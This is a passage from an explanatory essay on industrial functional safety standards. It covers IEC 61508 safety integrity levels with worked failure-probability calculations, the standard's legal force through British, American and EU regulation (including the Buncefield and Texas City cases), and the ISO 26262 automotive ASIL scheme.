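"Occasionally" means no more than one demand a year. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly that many hours. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in 1,000 will allow an accident about once every 1,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour.

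The level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or brake. Redmill objects to phrases like "a SIL 3 pump" because a pump's safety depends on where it is installed. If one controller carries out several functions, IEC 61508 applies the requirements of the highest SIL to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This gives companies a good reason to keep emergency shutdown separate from less critical functions.

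Redmill also found a conflict with British law, which requires companies to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Nobody can judge what is practicable until designers have compared options and costs, but the SIL has to be fixed before they start.

### A worked example

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. A shutdown system must then close a valve, and if it fails the reactor explodes. The company will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) is:

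10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 range. The design still has to meet the calculated figure, because a system with a PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁴ would also be in that range but would allow almost twice as many explosions as the company tolerates.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. An independent relief valve that works nine times out of ten would relax the requirement to 5 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. So would a claim that the control system lets the pressure rise only once in 50 years. A lower SIL is cheaper to meet, so companies may be tempted to choose optimistic inputs. According to Brazendale, the 1995 draft guarded against this by not letting a company assume fewer than one demand in ten years from a control system unless that system had itself gone through the standard's process.

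The simplest design has one channel, meaning one complete chain of sensor, controller and valve. Assume that it suffers dangerous failures that nobody notices at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years, and that staff test it once a year (T = 8,760 hours). A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the resulting formula, which ignores the short time needed for repairs:

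PFD₁ = λT / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is almost nine times too high. The company could add a second channel, so that either one can shut the reactor down. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives an approximation for such a pair:

PFD₂ ≈ (4/3) × PFD₁² + β × PFD₁

The first term covers separate failures in both channels. It includes the factor 4/3 because each channel is most likely to be in a failed state late in the interval, just before a test, so the average probability that both are failed at once is higher than the product of their individual averages. The second term covers common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, disables both channels. β is the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that have a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a sudden common-cause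 failure also leaves the function unavailable for half the test interval on average, so the second channel gives no protection against it.

With β at 10%, the calculation is:

PFD₂ ≈ 0.26 × 10⁻⁴ + 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴

The pair passes, but common causes account for about 94% of the remaining risk. Changing the assumptions shows how much depends on them.

| Design | Separate failures | Common-cause failures | Total PFD | Meets 5 × 10⁻⁴? |
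|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | Not applicable | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | No |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Two channels, β = 20% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Two channels, β = 10%, test every six months | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |

Ignoring common causes of failure would put the same equipment in the SIL 4 range. The design no longer meets its target once β reaches 11%, and a third identical channel would hardly help, because it could remove only the small first term. Testing twice as often, or protecting the channels from shared causes of failure, would help far more.

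The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces longer formulas that also account for repair times and failures that a system's own diagnostics detect. These formulas come from Part 6, which IEC (2010) describes as information and guidelines. Part 6 also contains a method for accounting for common-cause failures. The forthcoming edition of Part 2 introduces requirements on such failures, according to Genorma's summary, *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

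A second channel also brings more false alarms, since either channel can stop the plant. In an extract from the 1995 draft, Brazendale shows single-channel controllers causing an unnecessary shutdown every 1.6 to 1.9 years, and fully duplicated ones every 0.8 to 1.4 years. False alarms can be dangerous as well as expensive. Redmill gives the example of a fire system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

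### Limits on what a calculation can justify

Testing the single channel every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, would lower its calculated PFD to 5 × 10⁻⁴ without the cost of a second channel, but this relies entirely on the failure rate being right. Brazendale warned of "the numbers game", and the draft limited it by requiring designs to survive a certain number of faults whatever the calculation showed.

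The number depended on the SIL, how well engineers understood the component, and what share of its failures automatic diagnostics could catch. For SIL 3, a simple component with predictable failures and good data needed backup against one fault unless it had highly effective diagnostics. A microprocessor needed backup against one fault with such diagnostics and against two without them. The pair of channels in the example would therefore pass only if any microprocessors in it had highly effective diagnostics. At SIL 4, microprocessors needed both these diagnostics and backup against two faults.

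The draft also set strict conditions for combining separate protection systems to claim a higher SIL. The systems had to be physically separate, measure different things, use different technologies, and follow different maintenance and test procedures. They could not share parts or services whose failure would disable them together, and any support system they did share had to fail mostly in a safe direction. A designer who could not meet all these conditions had to show by analysis that joint failures were much less likely than the target allowed.

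Redmill once heard somebody say that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", and called this dangerous as a general rule. In the example, the hardware calculation puts each channel alone in the SIL 2 range and the pair in the SIL 3 range, but it leaves out programming mistakes, which would disable both channels together if they ran the same program.

### Graded techniques for software

IEC 61508 addresses software mistakes through tables of techniques. A December 1997 draft of Part 3 has nineteen tables, covering work from the first specification to later modifications. Each table grades techniques by SIL, as in these examples.

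| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coding standard | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Analyse the code without running it | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Estimate reliability from statistical tests | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
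| Prove properties mathematically | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Let the system reconfigure itself while running | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique must record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The same applies to using a technique that the table advises against. Some entries are alternatives to each other. At SIL 4, for example, the draft highly recommends formal, mathematical methods for writing the specification, but a team can choose semi-formal ones such as state diagrams instead.

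The 2010 edition adds an informal scale of rigour, which The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023) sets out for assessors. The lowest grade, for SIL 1 and 2, allows techniques with few or no objective criteria for success, such as tests chosen by judgement. SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where they are available, such as a measure of test coverage. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available, which may mean formal proof. The 98-page guide does not fully cover SIL 4.

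The assessor's independence also increases with the SIL. The guide gives the minimum for people assessing software:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person not involved in the work |
| 2 | An independent person or department, depending on the project |
| 3 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the project |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

An "independent organisation" can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. A large manufacturer may therefore be able to assess its own SIL 4 software, while a small one may have to hire outsiders even at lower levels.

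### How this differs from DO-178

DO-178 grades software mainly by the harm a failure could cause, whereas a SIL reflects how much risk reduction the safety function must provide. Adding a relief valve to a plant can lower a SIL, even though an explosion would be just as deadly.

IEC 61508's software requirements are easier to negotiate in practice than DO-178B's, although they look more prescriptive because IEC 61508's tables list methods, while DO-178B's objectives are mostly results to demonstrate. A developer can depart from an IEC 61508 table by persuading an assessor, who may work for the same company, but an aircraft maker has to persuade a certification authority. The strictness of IEC 61508 therefore depends more than DO-178B's on who assesses the software and whether anyone outside the company looks at the result.

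Unlike DO-178, IEC 61508 ties its software techniques to the same SILs that set numerical targets for the whole safety function. This link has drawn the most persistent criticism.

### The missing link between techniques and failure rates

Redmill argues that a company can credibly claim that simple hardware with a known failure history meets a SIL, but normally cannot make that claim for software, because following the listed techniques does not necessarily produce the target failure rate. He repeats Hamilton and Rees's warning against the false argument that a system is SIL 3 because SIL 3 was required and the SIL 3 process was followed. Following the process is evidence of care and should increase confidence in the system, but it does not measure the system itself.

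Bishop (2005) says more bluntly in *SILs and Software* that there is "no technical basis" for the link. The number of faults in a program tends to grow with its length. Good commercial practice might leave three faults per 1,000 lines, which means three in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, so the same techniques can hardly produce the same failure rate in both.

Bishop, who worked at the safety consultancy Adelard and City University in London, proposed a way to connect the two. Faults that cause frequent failures show up in testing, and faults that almost never cause one add little risk. The worst faults are in between, causing a failure about once in the whole test period. If a program starts with N dangerous faults and testers run it realistically for T hours, fixing each fault when it appears, the dangerous failure rate afterwards is at most:

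N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

Over 10,000 hours of testing, a continuous SIL 1 function can average no more than 0.27 dangerous faults, which means roughly a 73% chance of having none. For SIL 4, that chance must be 99.97%.

He then applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, written with a process that complied with SIL 1. Its developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula guaranteed only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, on average. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula may well have been too pessimistic, but nothing in the evidence came close to supporting SIL 1. (Other protection made up the difference, and the system as a whole met its safety requirements.)

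Defenders can reply that IEC 61508 gives no such guarantee. The 1997 draft states that choosing techniques from the tables "does not guarantee by itself" the required integrity, and it tells assessors to consider whether developers understand their methods and whether the methods suit the problem. Fowler treats SILs as a way to match confidence to risk, with stricter design standards and more rigorous work for more dangerous applications. He adds that, by IEC's definition, a SIL is not a property of a system or component. In its summary of Part 3 of the third edition, IEC says the new text will distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its software achieves, which is a grade with no failure rate attached.

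The critics accept part of this. Redmill did not want to abolish SILs, and thought the numbers gave different industries a common reference point. Bishop's formula implies that software must have about a tenth as many dangerous faults with each step up in SIL. This justifies demanding more rigour to some degree, although he added that it is hard to tell how much each technique contributes.

This is a good defence of ranking software by rigour, but it does not justify the numbers, because a ranking could use letters, as DO-178 does. The numbers can also mislead. The worked example's total of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ assumes that software never fails. If both channels run a program that fails on one demand in 1,000, the true figure is about 1.5 × 10⁻³, three times the limit, but the hardware calculation still passes.

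For a shutdown system like this one, direct testing could close much of the gap. After accounting for the hardware, the software is allowed about 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. By the same arithmetic that rules out testing for airliners, a tester could support that figure with 99% confidence after about 115,000 simulated demands without a failure, which would take 80 days at one a minute. The simulated demands would have to be realistic, which is difficult. Statistical testing is the only technique in the 1997 draft's tables that directly estimates the targeted failure probability, yet the draft merely recommends it at SIL 3. For software that acts continuously, such testing is impractical at SIL 3 because it would take far too long.

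## How IEC 61508 gained legal force in process plants and machinery

No general law in Britain, the United States or the European Union requires a company to follow IEC 61508. Legislators wrote broad safety duties, and regulators, courts and customers then used the standard, or a version of it for one industry, to judge whether a company had met them. In process plants that judgement often comes once the equipment is running, and sometimes only after an accident, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy the aviation regulator before it can sell an airliner.

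### Britain's general duty

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ladkin's *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (2019) traces this duty, which engineers call ALARP, to the 1949 case Edwards v National Coal Board. Under that decision, an employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop reducing it only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution under the Act, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

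A duty this open needs a benchmark, because nobody can work out from the Act how many sensors a reactor should have. According to Ladkin, HSE has used conformity with IEC 61508 since the late 1990s as a guideline for deciding whether to take enforcement action when a computer-based safety system has harmed someone. The evidence for this is thin, because Ladkin relies on what HSE officers have told him and other specialists over the years, including one statement on a mailing list whose archive he could not find.

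Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reports on a seminar at which a delegate complained that some inspectors seemed to be using IEC 61508 as "a de facto regulation", and that some seemed to be applying it to older installations they had already accepted, especially ones built from relays. Redmill, the critic of SILs, replied that HSE did not demand the standard and gave no particular credit to companies for claiming to use it, although using it might persuade inspectors that a company valued best practice. Both accounts could be right, because HSE can let a company choose its method and still ask, after an accident, why it did less than the standard requires.

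A company could carry out every step of IEC 61508 correctly and still lose in an English court because it had decided at the start to tolerate too much risk. Ladkin stresses that the court, not an engineering assessor, ultimately decides whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Because French and German law compare risks differently, IEC 61508 covers this principle only in an informative, non-binding part.

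HSE's reliance on the standard also matters to the people who revise it. During the dispute over cybersecurity in IEC 61508, someone raised the duty of care in a small group of specialists, and the chair answered that "we are not concerned with the law here". Ladkin argued that the group should be concerned with it. An operator's legal duty covers hazards that an intruder could cause, and if the committee removed those hazards from the hazard analysis, HSE could no longer use the standard as its benchmark. A colleague who chaired the French committee had consulted the French government, which advised that removing them would conflict with French law too.

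### Major-hazard sites and the Buncefield explosion

Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances face stricter rules, which European countries adopted after the Seveso disaster. The British version in force in 2005, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH), required operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Operators of the most hazardous sites also had to send the regulator a safety report.

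The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire was one of these sites. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident, petrol was flowing into a tank there on the night of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but all three of the gauge's alarms depended on the stuck reading, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the petrol rose too high, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They had assumed the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

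Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the toll could have been much worse on a working day, when the neighbouring industrial estate would have been busy.

The missing padlock was a systematic failure, which no calculation from component failure rates would have revealed. The gauge's failure was easier to foresee, because the gauge had stuck intermittently since August, but neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors had responded effectively.

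The courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. At the sentencing in July 2010, the judge blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency than on cost-cutting.

In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called on regulators and operators to agree on one method for setting the SIL of overfill protection. The method was to follow BS EN 61511, the British edition of IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants. The board also called on operators to fit automatic overfill protection that met the same standard and was physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It found that, more than eight years after the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared, the industry applied none of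 the existing methods for choosing a SIL consistently.

The board expected the regulators to treat its recommendations as the minimum necessary to comply with the existing law, and did not ask Parliament for a new one. It also wanted any higher standards in revised guidance to be legally enforceable. Operators would have to demonstrate in their safety reports that they had applied the agreed method. The requirement to take "all measures necessary" could therefore come to include a SIL assessment without a change to the regulations.

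A joint task group of regulators and industry had proposed better overfill protection in October 2006 but had not recommended automatic systems. The independent board did recommend them, and acknowledged that this was a significantly higher standard than most depots met. It had not carried out detailed cost-benefit assessments where it thought the need for action was obvious. A successor group then worked to put the recommendations into practice. Its members were senior representatives of trade associations, regulators and trade unions, according to PSLG's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. By 2011 the regulators reported agreement on improved standards for every British site that stored large volumes of petrol. Industry helped to write the details after an explosion and the independent board had raised the level of ambition.

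### OSHA's rule and the letters on S84

In the United States, the main route to legal force is a process safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued in 1992. It covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of most flammable liquids and gases. The rule's text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which American engineers shorten to RAGAGEP. Inspection and testing procedures must follow such practices too.

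OSHA chose not to write all the relevant industry standards into the rule, so companies had to guess which ones it would accept. In November 1999 ISA, the American society whose committee had written the S84 standard for safety systems in process plants, asked whether OSHA would accept it. OSHA (2000) replied that it considered S84 to be recognised good practice. An employer would count as complying if it documented its choice of S84 and met all of S84's requirements and the rule's own requirements for safety systems. OSHA added that S84 was not the only acceptable practice.

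The letter also covered the many plants outside the process safety rule. Every American employer has a general duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. OSHA warned that an employer might violate this duty if its safety systems did not conform to S84 and the resulting hazards could seriously harm workers.

The 2004 edition of S84 adopted the text of IEC 61511 with one addition. An ISA press release, *OSHA Endorses ISA-84 Standards for Use in Process Safety Management* (2006), quotes a second letter in which OSHA gave this edition the same status. An international standard based on IEC 61508 had become an accepted way to meet an American regulation, although OSHA had never written it into the rule.

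The addition was a clause to protect older plants. Angela Summers, a safety consultant, writes in *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* that OSHA had asked for such a clause when it reviewed the 1996 edition, and endorsed the standard after confirming that the clause was there. Under the clause, the owner of a safety system built to earlier practices does not have to rebuild it to the new standard, but must "determine and document" that it is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating safely. The wording is almost identical to the part of OSHA's rule that deals with old equipment, and OSHA probably asked for the clause to keep the standard consistent with the law.

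Summers warns that the clause protects only equipment, not procedures, training or record-keeping, and that a change to the process can end that protection. She cites an explosion in April 2004 that killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois. OSHA alleged that nobody had maintained, inspected or tested the plant's controllers, and that access to them was uncontrolled. The company had installed them before S84 became an American national standard in 1997, but OSHA still named S84 as an example of the good practice that the company had failed to document. OSHA also cited the company for failing to determine the SILs that its systems needed.

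OSHA later explained to its inspectors how to enforce documents it had not written. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), by the agency's head of enforcement, confirmed that employers choose which good practices to adopt. If an employer departs from an applicable "shall" in its chosen standard, OSHA presumes a violation, and the employer has to explain why its approach is still good practice. Departing from a "should" creates no such presumption. A company does not have to upgrade an existing plant to meet a stricter new edition unless that edition is explicitly retroactive, but it must still show that old equipment is safe.

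Committee members therefore influence the legal force of each clause by choosing its verb. A company that dislikes an expensive requirement may gain nearly as much by weakening "shall" to "should" as by deleting the clause. OSHA keeps a check on this. Galassi told inspectors to notify headquarters of any standard that appeared to have become less protective, and noted that the agency had sometimes decided that published provisions no longer reflected good practice.

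### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. OSHA's rule was nearly 13 years old by then. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident and blamed safety failings at all levels of BP. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the board also faulted OSHA for failing to enforce the rule at plants like this one. OSHA had focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of a rare explosion.

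BP settled with OSHA that September. It paid $21 million and agreed to hire outside experts, subject to OSHA's approval, to audit the refinery's management of process safety. It also had to carry out all of their feasible recommendations. In June 2006 the experts recommended that the refinery implement S84. The rule had left BP free to choose another good practice, but the settlement made this recommendation enforceable.

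Inspectors returned in May 2009 and concluded that BP had not done the work. OSHA's *Notification of Failure to Abate Alleged Violations* (2009) lists the equipment piece by piece. In a typical item, BP had identified a remaining risk of fire, explosion or toxic release but had not assigned it to any safety function, or had planned a safety function and not installed it. OSHA charged $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000 per item. The table compares the proposed penalties, taken from OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection*, with what BP later agreed to pay.

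| Allegation | Items | Proposed penalty | Agreed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to implement S84 | 242, later 213 | $50.82 million | $44.73 million |
| Failure to study pressure-relief devices | 28 | $5.88 million | $5.88 million |
| New violations of the process safety rule | 439 | $30.73 million | $13 million |

The reduction in the first row corrected a clerical error in which OSHA had listed 29 of the S84 items twice. BP paid the remaining amounts in the first two rows in full under a 2010 settlement, without admitting any violation. It agreed to pay the $13 million in 2012, when 30 of the new citations were still in dispute.

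Under the 2010 settlement with OSHA, BP set aside $500 million, about ten times the penalty for the first two rows, to correct the refinery's pressure-relief and safety systems. The settlement measured the risk reduction each hazard still needed in tenfold steps, much like those between SILs. If a hazard needed at least three more steps, BP had to start acting within 72 hours and bring the shortfall down to two steps within 90 days. If it could not, it had to shut the process down, unless OSHA accepted another plan.

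BP also had to pay for independent experts to check a random tenth of the newly installed safety systems, and OSHA could block the experts' appointment. The refinery manager's bonus depended partly on meeting the deadlines. By July 2012, OSHA had found through inspections that BP had corrected all the items in the first two rows.

The Texas City case supports parts of both explanations for strict standards. The S84 committee wrote a detailed standard before OSHA endorsed it, so strictness did not depend on a regulator's approval. But 13 years after the first edition, the refinery was still not fully following the standard, even with a settlement in force, and it did so only under close supervision. Accident sites are a biased sample, because other companies may have adopted S84 promptly and never attracted an inspector's attention.

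### Machinery and the presumption of conformity

Under European law, a manufacturer must meet the essential safety requirements in the Machinery Directive before selling a machine. One of these is that a fault in a control system's hardware or software must not lead to a hazardous situation. The directive does not specify how to achieve this.

*AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) explains how manufacturers can use standards to show that a machine meets the law. The EU publishes a list of harmonised standards in its Official Journal, and the list for machinery had 529 entries. If a manufacturer fully applies one of these standards, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that doubts the machine's safety has to rebut that presumption. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show for itself that the machine meets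 the law.

The list of harmonised standards omits IEC 61508 but includes two standards for the safety controls of machines, EN 62061 and EN ISO 13849-1, which Becker and colleagues describe as derived from it. The manufacturer of the rotating-blade machine in IEC's introductory guide could use either one to design the interlock that stops the blade. For most machines, the manufacturer can then declare conformity itself and sell throughout the EU without an outside examination. IEC 61508 remains a common reference where no harmonised standard applies, and ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, refers readers to it for software. In Germany, compliance with standards can count in a manufacturer's favour in a liability dispute.

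Harmonised standards are especially valuable to makers of certain dangerous machines, such as some saws and presses. The directive normally requires an outside examination or an approved quality system for these, but a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards in full can assess the machine itself. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the directive in January 2027, removes this option for six categories of product, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Their makers will have to use a notified body, an independent examiner designated by a national government. Becker and colleagues, writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, attribute the stricter treatment of AI to the lack of experience with it in safety functions.

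The new regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. Machine makers will therefore be legally required to address a problem for which the IEC 61508 committee set no binding requirements beyond the hazard analysis. The Commission will also be able to adopt its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable ones. It will rarely want to do that work, but the possibility should discourage a committee from stalling or producing a weak standard.

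### Contracts, certificates and insurers

A plant owner can make IEC 61508 binding on a supplier by writing it into the purchase contract, even where no regulator requires it. Suppliers sell the same product to many such customers, so it is convenient to have TÜV or a similar body assess it once and issue a certificate. By 2002 the instrument maker MTL was selling certified modules with failure data that buyers could use in their own calculations, according to Process Engineering.

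People disagreed about whether buyers needed certificates, and the confusion presumably brought certifiers more business. Clive de Salis, a consultant who spoke at the 2002 seminar, held that designers had to use equipment certified for the required SIL or better. MTL's worked example included two trip amplifiers without IEC 61508 certificates, which the company justified with failure data and by connecting them so that either could trigger the safety function.

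De Salis also warned buyers that a cheap device might qualify for a SIL only if the plant's staff tested it several times a year, because the manufacturer tells the certifier how often users should test it. He advised them to specify the shortest acceptable interval between tests in the contract. He noted that HSE held the plant's owner responsible for ensuring that the installation was right, so a certificate did not transfer that responsibility to the supplier.

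The Buncefield switch passed through such a chain of purchases. The COMAH Competent Authority found that its maker, TAV Engineering, should have asked what the customer would use it for. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that ordered and installed it, should have obtained the technical data and passed it on to the depot. Both firms knew the industry, but they did not convey in their orders that the switch needed its padlock to work safely. Naming a standard in the contract would not have fixed this unless somebody had also checked that the parties followed it.

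Insurers have an interest in making such checks because they pay for much of the damage when a plant explodes. Summers notes that insurers sometimes require companies to follow specific standards. But policies are private contracts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often insurers do this or whether they charge compliant companies less.

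## How carmakers and other sectors renegotiated IEC 61508

IEC committees that write standards for particular industries must build on IEC 61508, but they may adapt it. Most large industries wanted changes. Carmakers changed it more than most, working through ISO, where IEC's rule did not apply.

The bargaining started before IEC 61508 was finished. Wilson of HSE and Black of BP gave an insiders' account in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (1997). They reported that most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk, companies had different relationships with their regulators, and owners feared that existing plants would have to meet the new rules. The drafters mostly settled these disputes by wording requirements so that they could be met in several ways. When some countries objected that safety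 management was outside the group's remit, the drafters reworded a few paragraphs and retitled the section "management of functional safety", but kept the requirements.

IEC 61508 was harder to apply to cars. The standard assumes that designers add safety functions to dangerous equipment that has its own control system, but a car's brakes and steering are both control system and safety system. Engineers can test a plant's shutdown system on site, while a carmaker approves a design before mass-producing it. Renesas, a chipmaker, adds that many suppliers contribute to each car and that limits on cost, weight and space push them to combine functions. Car companies struggled to follow IEC 61508 fully and to justify their departures from it.

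### From a German expert group to ISO 26262

British companies had begun writing guidance for vehicle software through the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), which published general guidelines in 1994 and rules for the C programming language in 1998. Many of the engineers moving into software at the time knew more about mechanics than about software, according to Embedded Computing Design's *A brief history of MISRA in the automotive industry* (2014). The 1994 guidelines already graded failures by how well a driver could still control the car, which IEC 61508 does not do.

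Germany led the next stage. Ross (2016), in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, recalls that the industry took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001. Letters between the carmakers' association and the TÜV inspection bodies led to an expert group of vehicle and equipment makers, which Ross joined in 2004 as an employee of the brake supplier Continental Teves. That year the group outlined a car standard and began working out the details with French colleagues. An ISO working group first met in Berlin in autumn 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain also took part. People were still calling the text the "FAKRA-Norm", after the German committee.

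France and Germany could not pass the standard by themselves because, under the rules in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve an international standard. The participants had hoped for a lean standard, but the one ISO published in November 2011 had ten parts and about 1,000 requirements.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

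ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers rate a malfunction in a particular driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the situation arises. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, through C2, where at least 90% usually can, to C3, where fewer than 90% usually can.

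Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the table that converts the ratings into a level. Its entries for S3, the worst severity, are as follows.

| How often the situation arises | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: less than once a year | None | None | A |
| E2: a few times a year | None | A | B |
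| E3: once a month or more | A | B | C |
| E4: almost every drive | B | C | D |

Adding the three numbers is a quick way to find the ASIL: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Half of the 36 combinations have lower totals, so they get no ASIL and need only ordinary quality management. Only one combination gives D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists inadvertent airbag deployment and some kinds of self-steering as examples of D, failed brake lights as B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as A.

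Suppose the motor that assists the steering turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed. The crash could kill (S3), and people drive at speed on almost every trip (E4). If the engineers think fewer than 90% of drivers could hold the car in its lane, the rating is C3, the sum is 10, and the steering has to meet ASIL D. If they think 90% or slightly more could, the same fault is rated C2 and the steering has to meet only ASIL C.

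A company could test this on real drivers. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers can cope, it needs 29 in a row who do, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For C1 it needs 299 in a row. Companies can use expert judgement instead. Galaske, Farid and Bengler point out in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that the industry's code of practice sets no quantifiable requirements for such reviews.

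Exposure is also ambiguous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that engineers may measure it by how often a situation occurs or by its share of total operating time. A family's annual drive over the Alps is rare by the first measure but might make up a noticeable share of their driving time that year.

### How far engineers agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently specialists apply the scheme. They formed three groups of four, and most of the participants had taken part in international ISO 26262 committee discussions. Each group rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. The groups discussed the ratings for 25 minutes, then swapped members and repeated the exercise.

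In the first round, no two groups gave either hazard the same level. In the second, two groups rated the collision C, while the third decided that it needed no ASIL, a gap of three levels. The researchers then handed out rules for rating severity and controllability by speed, distance and similar factors. In the next round, all three groups again disagreed on both hazards. They first agreed in the last round, on A for the braking hazard, but their collision ratings still differed. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, the exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

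Twelve people and two hazards are a small sample, and a pod with no steering wheel is an awkward case for a scheme that asks what the driver can do. A much larger set of ratings gives a better impression. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all concerning a vehicle that drives off or accelerates when it should not. After joint training, two engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed about 90% of the time. They had an easier task, however, because they were checking finished analyses of one type of malfunction. (Wu and colleagues also tried nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on the same cases. The models were good at naming who was at risk but poor at assigning the ASIL.)

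None of the 3,000 cases got a level above C, although *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* counts some kinds of unwanted acceleration as D. Those cases may have been milder. But Khastgir and colleagues say that carmakers always prefer lower levels because they keep development costs down, and that this can bias the ratings. As a safeguard, ISO 26262 requires someone from another department or organisation to review the hazard analysis, whatever level it arrives at.

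### What a level costs and how to split it

The steering example shows what hangs on the choice between C2 and C3.

| Requirement | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Share of single faults that are safe or covered by a safeguard | 97% | 99% |
| Share of hidden secondary faults detected or noticed | 80% | 90% |
| Tests that inject faults into software units | Recommended | Highly recommended |
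| MC/DC | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Who assesses functional safety | Someone from another team | Someone from another department or organisation |

The hardware target for ASIL D is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508. A million cars that each run 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours. At the ASIL D limit, that fleet would have four dangerous hardware failures a year for each hazard the target covers.

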